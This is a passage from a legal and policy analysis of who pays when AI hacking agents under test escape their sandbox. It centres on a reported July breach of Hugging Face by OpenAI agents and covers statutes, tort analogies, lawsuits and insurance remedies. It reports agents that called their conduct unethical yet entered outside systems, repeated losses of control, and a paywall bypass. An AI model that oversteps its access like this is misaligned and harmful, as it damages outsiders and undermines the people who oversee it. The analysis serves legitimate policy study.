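For Hugging Face, section 502 looks more promising than either the federal statute or negligence. It requires knowledge instead of intent. It also expressly lets a computer's owner recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything, so Hugging Face would not have to overcome courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely financial loss. A plaintiff generally has three years from discovering the damage to sue, so Hugging Face could wait until mid-2029 and first see how a judge interprets "knowingly" in LASST's case.

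That judge will have to remember that section 502 is also a criminal law. A broad reading would help victims, but it could also expose an engineer to prosecution for restarting a test she should have left switched off.

### If the agents were employees

LASST's other argument, that the agents themselves knew, would be much stronger if the agents were human. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), the driver of a horse-drawn bus pulled across the road to block a rival, and the rival's bus overturned. The company had expressly forbidden this but had to pay because the driver was trying to win passengers for it.

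The comparison fits the July breach in several ways. OpenAI set the agents' task, ran them on its own equipment and stood to benefit from the results. California courts ask whether the wrong was a typical risk of the employer's business, and a break-in is a fairly typical risk of a business that trains hacking agents. In *Lisa M. v. Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), the California Supreme Court refused to hold a hospital liable for a technician who sexually assaulted a patient, because he had acted for purely personal reasons. The agents had no such reasons and attacked Hugging Face to do well on a test.

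The agents' written reasoning is evidence of what they recognised. Bot Mutiny quotes passages that LASST took from the published reports. In them, some agents' reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". If a human employee had written this before breaking into a company, prosecutors could have used it to prove knowledge.

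But an employer answers for a wrong committed by another person, and the law does not treat a program as a person. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. If an AI agent is an instrument, then OpenAI did whatever the agent did, which helps LASST. But an instrument has no knowledge to attribute to its owner, so LASST still has to prove what OpenAI's staff knew.

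Bruce Schneier's proposal to treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it could fill this gap, if courts also accepted the model's written reasoning as evidence of knowledge. That would be risky, because a developer could then train its models to write down less of their reasoning, and the victim would lose some of the best evidence of what happened.

Section 502 already makes parents liable, up to a limit, when their child breaks into a computer. The legislature could have written a similar rule for developers when it passed AB 316, but it removed a defence instead. OpenAI can argue that the legislature left out such a rule deliberately. LASST can answer that parents' liability needs a special rule because a child is a separate person, and that software needs no such rule because it is just something the company uses.

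### If the agents were animals

Like an AI model, an animal acts on its own and can't be sued, so claims are brought against its owner. At common law, the keeper of a tiger is liable for an attack however strong the cage was. A dog's owner is liable without proof of carelessness if he knew the dog was dangerous, and many American states no longer require proof that he knew.

A dog-bite victim has to show that the owner knew the dog tended to bite, but not that he knew about the particular attack. If the same rule applied to developers, a model's earlier escapes would count as a first bite. OpenAI had found agents outside their limits by 5 July, so Hugging Face would win on this point without any evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew a week later.

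But the animal rules make an owner pay compensation without making him guilty of assault. Likewise, they cannot establish the knowledge that section 502 requires. They support strict liability, which judges or legislators could adopt separately. A developer can also copy its model 1,200 times overnight, or reward it in training for getting past access controls. It has much more control over what its model becomes than an owner has over his dog, which is a reason to treat it more strictly.

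Escaped agents may be more like wandering cattle than biting dogs, since most of the known damage they have done has been to property and working time. The traditional English rule made a cattle owner pay when his cows ate a neighbour's wheat. Much of the American West instead left crop farmers to fence the cattle out. California moved from the western rule towards the English one in the 1870s, as farming grew more important than ranching.

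California's attorney general is now making a similar argument about agents. He says in his complaint that businesses and the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Hugging Face could have kept better track of its leaked credentials, but every organisation with a website would need to take such precautions if developers did not have to contain their agents.

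### Suits that avoid the question of intent

The attorney general's suit, filed on 16 November, is based on OpenAI's own decisions. The state alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. This approach lets the state focus on what OpenAI knew about the test, regardless of what it knew about Hugging Face.

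That can be enough for a public nuisance. In the 2017 case *People v. ConAgra*, a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older houses. The companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. The state did not have to prove they knew which child would swallow it.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators full details. Those incidents support a claim about July only if they happened earlier and OpenAI knew of them, but later incidents also matter for an order about future tests. Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

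Four advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together on 12 November. Like LASST, the groups seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, and Whitmer of LASST is one of their lawyers. The groups' complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

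OpenAI can reasonably point to other labs that have had the same problem when accused of being unusually careless, but doing so does little to support a claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

### What a new hacking law would have to decide

The Senate held a hearing on AI liability on 30 September, the day after LASST sued. The Hawley–Murphy bill covers civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents. Like the other bills now before Congress, it will lapse in January unless it passes first.

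Whether such a law would change the result in a case like Hugging Face's depends largely on the mental state it requires. The table lists the usual choices.

| Required mental state | What someone must prove | Public evidence from July |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | OpenAI wanted agents to enter outside systems | None |
| Knowledge | It knew they were doing so, or was almost certain they would | Weak |
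| Recklessness | It was aware of a serious risk and ignored it without good reason | Arguable, because it restarted tests two days after finding a compromise |
| Negligence | A careful developer would have recognised and reduced the risk | Stronger |
| None | The agents got in without permission | OpenAI has admitted it |

A law that required intent would mostly repeat the federal statute. Congress could instead create a crime that does not require intent, as it did with unsafe food. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a Baltimore warehouse. The prosecution had to prove that he had the authority to prevent the problem and failed to, but not that he meant to break the law.

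Employees who feared prison might refuse to talk to investigators, and the review of the July breach depended partly on conversations with OpenAI's staff. If criminal charges required recklessness, prosecutors could charge a manager who ignored a clear warning without threatening an engineer who misread an ambiguous one. There is much less reason to consider employees' state of mind when deciding compensation, because the hotel has the same bill to pay whatever they were thinking.

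Congress would also have to decide whom the law covers. If it applied to everyone who "used" an agent and required no fault, Anna could owe the hotel for a break-in she neither requested nor understood. A fairer law would make the developer answer for its own tests and hold an ordinary user liable only if the user was proven to be at least careless. A business such as the travel agency falls between the two, because it chose what its assistant could reach but did not train the model.

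## Whether anyone could pay

A victim can collect only what the defendant owns or has insured, whatever the victim has to prove. Strict liability makes a judgment easier to win, but a user who has only $50,000 to put towards a $10 million loss still can't pay the rest.

OpenAI could easily have paid for the July breach. By early August it had used three million hours of processor time to search more than seven billion log entries for traces of what its agents had done. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, valued that computing at $4 million to $15 million, although OpenAI may have diverted it from research instead of buying more.

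The next defendant may have much less money. Claims Journal reported that Meta blamed its own incident on a configuration error by Irregular, the outside testing company, and a court could find an evaluator solely at fault for such an accident. A developer could also move its riskiest tests into a subsidiary with few assets, because a parent company is generally not liable for its subsidiary's debts.

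### Why limited assets weaken the reason for care

Suppose a testing company worth $5 million runs a test with a 1 per cent chance of shutting down a group of hospitals and costing them $100 million. A better-isolated network would remove the risk and cost $200,000. The hospitals' expected loss is $1 million, so the network is worth five times its price. But the company cannot lose more than $5 million, so its own expected loss is only $50,000, and it saves $150,000 on average by leaving the network as it is.

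Economists call such a company *judgment-proof*. Higher damages would not change its decision, because judgments of $5 million and $100 million would both bankrupt it. Its directors might still buy the network to protect their reputation or to avoid hurting patients, but liability gives them little reason to.

Liability insurance can help with both problems, if insurers are willing to sell it. It gives the victim someone solvent to collect from, and an insurer that charges more for a badly isolated network gives the company a reason to isolate it better.

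### Exclusions in ordinary business policies

Since 2025, American insurers have been preparing to exclude AI from general liability insurance, the standard policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI in July 2025.

The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. If the travel agency's assistant told customers that a hotelier was a convicted thief, an agency with either exclusion would probably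 have to pay his claim and its own legal fees itself.

Insurers adopted the forms quickly. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports 4,078 state-level filing records by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025, with 2,369 already in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, and it covers filings rather than policies. An insurer that files one exclusion in 40 states may account for 40 records, and it can still leave the exclusion out of a particular customer's policy.

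The exclusions may make little difference to the hotel whose website crashed. Standard general liability policies mostly cover physical damage and already exclude lost data, so the agency's policy probably would not have paid for the lost bookings.

Thomas Bentz, an insurance lawyer quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, asks whether general liability or cyber insurance should cover an injury caused by an AI program. Many cyber policies exclude bodily injury. If the general liability policy excludes AI, a patient hurt by an escaped agent could get nothing from either policy.

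### Whether a cyber policy covers another company's test

A company in Hugging Face's position would normally claim first on its own cyber insurance policy. These policies typically cover investigators, repairs and lost income, purely financial losses that courts are reluctant to make a careless defendant pay for. Hugging Face had such expenses when it hired forensic specialists and replaced its credentials.

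Insurance specialists disagree about whether the policy would pay when the intruder is another company's model under test. Rosanes argues in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current policies require a human attacker, or malicious code that a human deployed. In Lowenstein Sandler's *Insurance and the evolving AI landscape*, Jeremy King, a lawyer who represents policyholders, says his group would argue that hacking cover does not necessarily depend on a human attacker. Browne Jacobson's *When AI goes off-script* calls the answer "far from clear", because insurers wrote their policies without autonomous systems in mind.

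Coverage will depend on the policy's wording. If a policy covers "unauthorised access" to the policyholder's network, an agent's use of stolen credentials seems to qualify. If it requires access by an unauthorised *person*, the insurer has a better argument for refusing the claim, though the victim could reply that OpenAI is a legal person and was running the agents. American courts tend to interpret unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. Hugging Face has not disclosed whether it made a claim.

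An insurer that pays a claim can usually sue, in its customer's place, whoever caused the loss. Hugging Face's insurer might therefore sue OpenAI even if Hugging Face preferred not to.

OpenAI's own liability insurance may not cover wilful harm. California law bars insurers from paying for a loss that the policyholder caused wilfully, but allows them to pay for carelessness. A victim who proves that a small testing company deliberately let its agents attack outsiders may win the case but get no insurance money, so proving negligence would be safer.

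### Cover designed for AI

Rosanes lists AI-specific insurance policies from Munich Re, Armilla, AXA XL and others. Most are designed for models that perform badly or give harmful answers, and none was designed specifically for an escape on the scale of July's.

Insurers usually negotiate limits privately, so typical limits are hard to know. A small American business often buys $1 million of general liability cover per accident. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement that year.

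How insurers set prices matters as much as the limit. The co-founder of Testudo, which covers businesses that use generative AI, told S&P Global that it can quote a price within an hour from general facts such as the customer's model provider and how the customer uses the model. This speed suits the travel agency, but an hour is too short to find out whether a model could escape its sandbox. Browne Jacobson suggests that insurers ask who is accountable for each autonomous system and what the system can access. Ed Ventham, a London broker, told Garlick in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* that he did not believe insurers were yet asking customers how they protect sensitive data from their models or manage AI-enabled software development.

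### Four ways to find the money

Governments have dealt before with companies that could not pay the damages they owed, in road traffic, nuclear power and oil shipping. The table applies four possible remedies to the $100 million hospital accident, using limits chosen for illustration.

| | Testing company pays | Others pay | Hospitals' remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $5 million | Nothing | $95 million |
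| Compulsory insurance of $25 million | $5 million | Insurer: $25 million | $70 million |
| Liability capped at $25 million, with a public backstop | Only its premium | Insurer: $25 million; government: $75 million | None |
| Industry fund paying up to $50 million | $5 million | Other companies: $50 million | $45 million |
| Punitive damages | $5 million | Nothing | $95 million |

**Compulsory insurance** would require a company to show that it had cover before running a dangerous test, as drivers must before using the road. In the example, the insurer would have to charge at least $250,000, which is more than the safer network costs. A $25 million policy could therefore lead the company to prevent a $100 million accident. But the insurer must be able to tell a safe network from an unsafe one, and there have been few accidents to learn from. If insurers refused to cover hacking tests, the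 requirement would amount to a ban, and small evaluators would probably be the first to stop.

Legislatures also forget to update the minimum. California required drivers to carry only $15,000 of cover for one person's injuries from 1967 until 2025.

Congress persuaded companies to build nuclear power stations by offering **a liability cap with a public backstop**. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators bought the roughly $60 million of private insurance then available, the government promised up to $500 million more, and total claims could not exceed the combined amount. Operators have since taken over most of the government's share. Each site now carries $500 million of insurance, and after a larger accident every operator in the country would have to contribute, up to about $16 billion in all.

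A liability cap leaves a company with no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap. That could be tolerable for nuclear reactors, which cannot run without a licence and regular inspections, but American AI developers need no licence to run a hacking test. Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee payment either. Japan set no limit on what the operator of the Fukushima plant owed, but the government still had to advance most of the compensation, which has passed ¥10 trillion.

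**An industry fund** would collect a levy from developers, perhaps based on how much computing they use, and pay victims when nobody else can. The United States has a fund like this for oil spills, which Congress financed largely through a tax of a few cents a barrel. It can pay when the spiller doesn't, then try to recover the money. The law behind it also covers some lost profits, so a similar AI fund could compensate the hotel for lost bookings. It might also pay if the hotel can't find out whose agent crashed its website.

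Under a flat levy, careful and careless developers pay the same, so the careful ones subsidise the rest. To avoid this, the fund would have to identify companies with bad records and charge them more.

Gabriel Weil proposes **punitive damages for near misses**, which would make a developer pay extra after a small accident that reveals a larger danger, while it still has the money to pay. The July breach is close to the kind of case he has in mind, because the agents did limited damage to a company that supplies software to much of the industry.

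But a court can award punitive damages only if a victim sues and proves a loss that the law compensates. Insurance is unlikely to help pay them. California does not allow insurers to cover punitive damages, and PropertyCasualty360's *General liability endorsements* (2025) describes an optional ISO exclusion for them, with a proposed start date of January 2026. A rich developer can pay victims without insurance, which fits the purpose of punishing the developer and not its insurer. But if a company has only $5 million, any award above that amount would probably go partly unpaid.

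Compulsory insurance seems the best starting point for outside evaluators and smaller developers, as long as the insurer inspects the test environment. A fund could pay victims who can't identify the developer. A cap on liability is harder to justify because the largest developers already run these tests without one.

### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face has not announced a lawsuit. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI executives instead, and on 25 July he publicly made two requests, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He asked OpenAI to publish the agents' traces, the step-by-step records of what they did. He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help people build cyber defences.

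The computing power was for the Hugging Face community, so it would not have been compensation in the usual sense. Even if the breach cost the company $10 million, which is a generous assumption, the computing power would have been worth ten times that. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI earns a margin of about 70 per cent on the computing it sells, so if the $100 million meant access at list prices, the cost to OpenAI would have been nearer $30 million.

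OpenAI had agreed to neither request when The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* appeared in late July, and it has not announced a grant of computing power since. OpenAI has described other help:

- access to its programme for vetted defenders
- support in using its models to improve Hugging Face's defences
- joint forensic work on the breach
- contributions to Hugging Face's own post-mortem

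It has partly met the request for traces by letting METR and Redwood read some of them. Forlini noted that its technical report contained no code and none of the agents' actual messages. Hugging Face's post-mortem did include code, along with evidence from its systems.

The Next Web argues that the industry needs new tools if a machine escaped by itself, but that OpenAI "owes an apology rather than a fund" if an engineer set up the sandbox badly. Legally, the engineer's mistake would probably put Hugging Face in the stronger position, because it could support a negligence claim. If nobody could have prevented the escape, Hugging Face would have to rely on strict liability.

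In July Delangue called the breach the first cyberattack by an autonomous agent, but on 2 August he said in an interview that engineers sometimes make mistakes and "that's what happened here" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He also called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents, and said that traces would show whether a person, the system or the AI was at fault.

### Why a victim might settle, and what stays private

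Hugging Face has good reasons to avoid a lawsuit besides keeping OpenAI as a customer. In September the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion, and even a $10 million award would be less than 0.1 per cent of that price. *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* (Forlini, 2026) lists OpenAI among Nvidia's major customers, so Nvidia may not want Hugging Face to sue it.

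A settlement can also include things a court would be unlikely to order in a damages claim, such as computing power or help from OpenAI's engineers. It could be quick, and Hugging Face would not have to reveal its security mistakes in court. OpenAI also has reason to settle, since it is preparing to sell shares to the public and wants investors to trust it. Neither company has announced a settlement.

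If Hugging Face had claimed on its insurance policy, it would probably need its insurer's agreement before giving up its right to sue. A victim that gives up this right may prevent its insurer from recovering the money, and can lose its cover as a result.

A private settlement would probably leave the main questions about July unanswered. OpenAI could give Hugging Face the full traces and the instructions its researchers wrote, on condition that nobody else saw them. No judge would decide whether OpenAI was careless to restart its tests on 7 July, or whether the cost of investigating a break-in counts as damage. The owners of the other accounts the agents entered would have no ruling to cite, and insurers would not learn what such an accident costs. Hugging Face has little reason to pay for a lawsuit whose precedent would mostly help others.

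Public authorities can recover some of this information. A settlement with Hugging Face would not bind state attorneys general, who can demand the same documents. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California's sued the company in November. A legislature could also require developers to report what they pay outsiders and why. American insurers have had to report medical malpractice payments, including settlements, to a federal data bank since 1990, and the government publishes figures from it without naming the doctors. Under a similar rule for AI accidents, Hugging Face could settle, and insurers and other developers would still learn what caused the accident and how much it cost.
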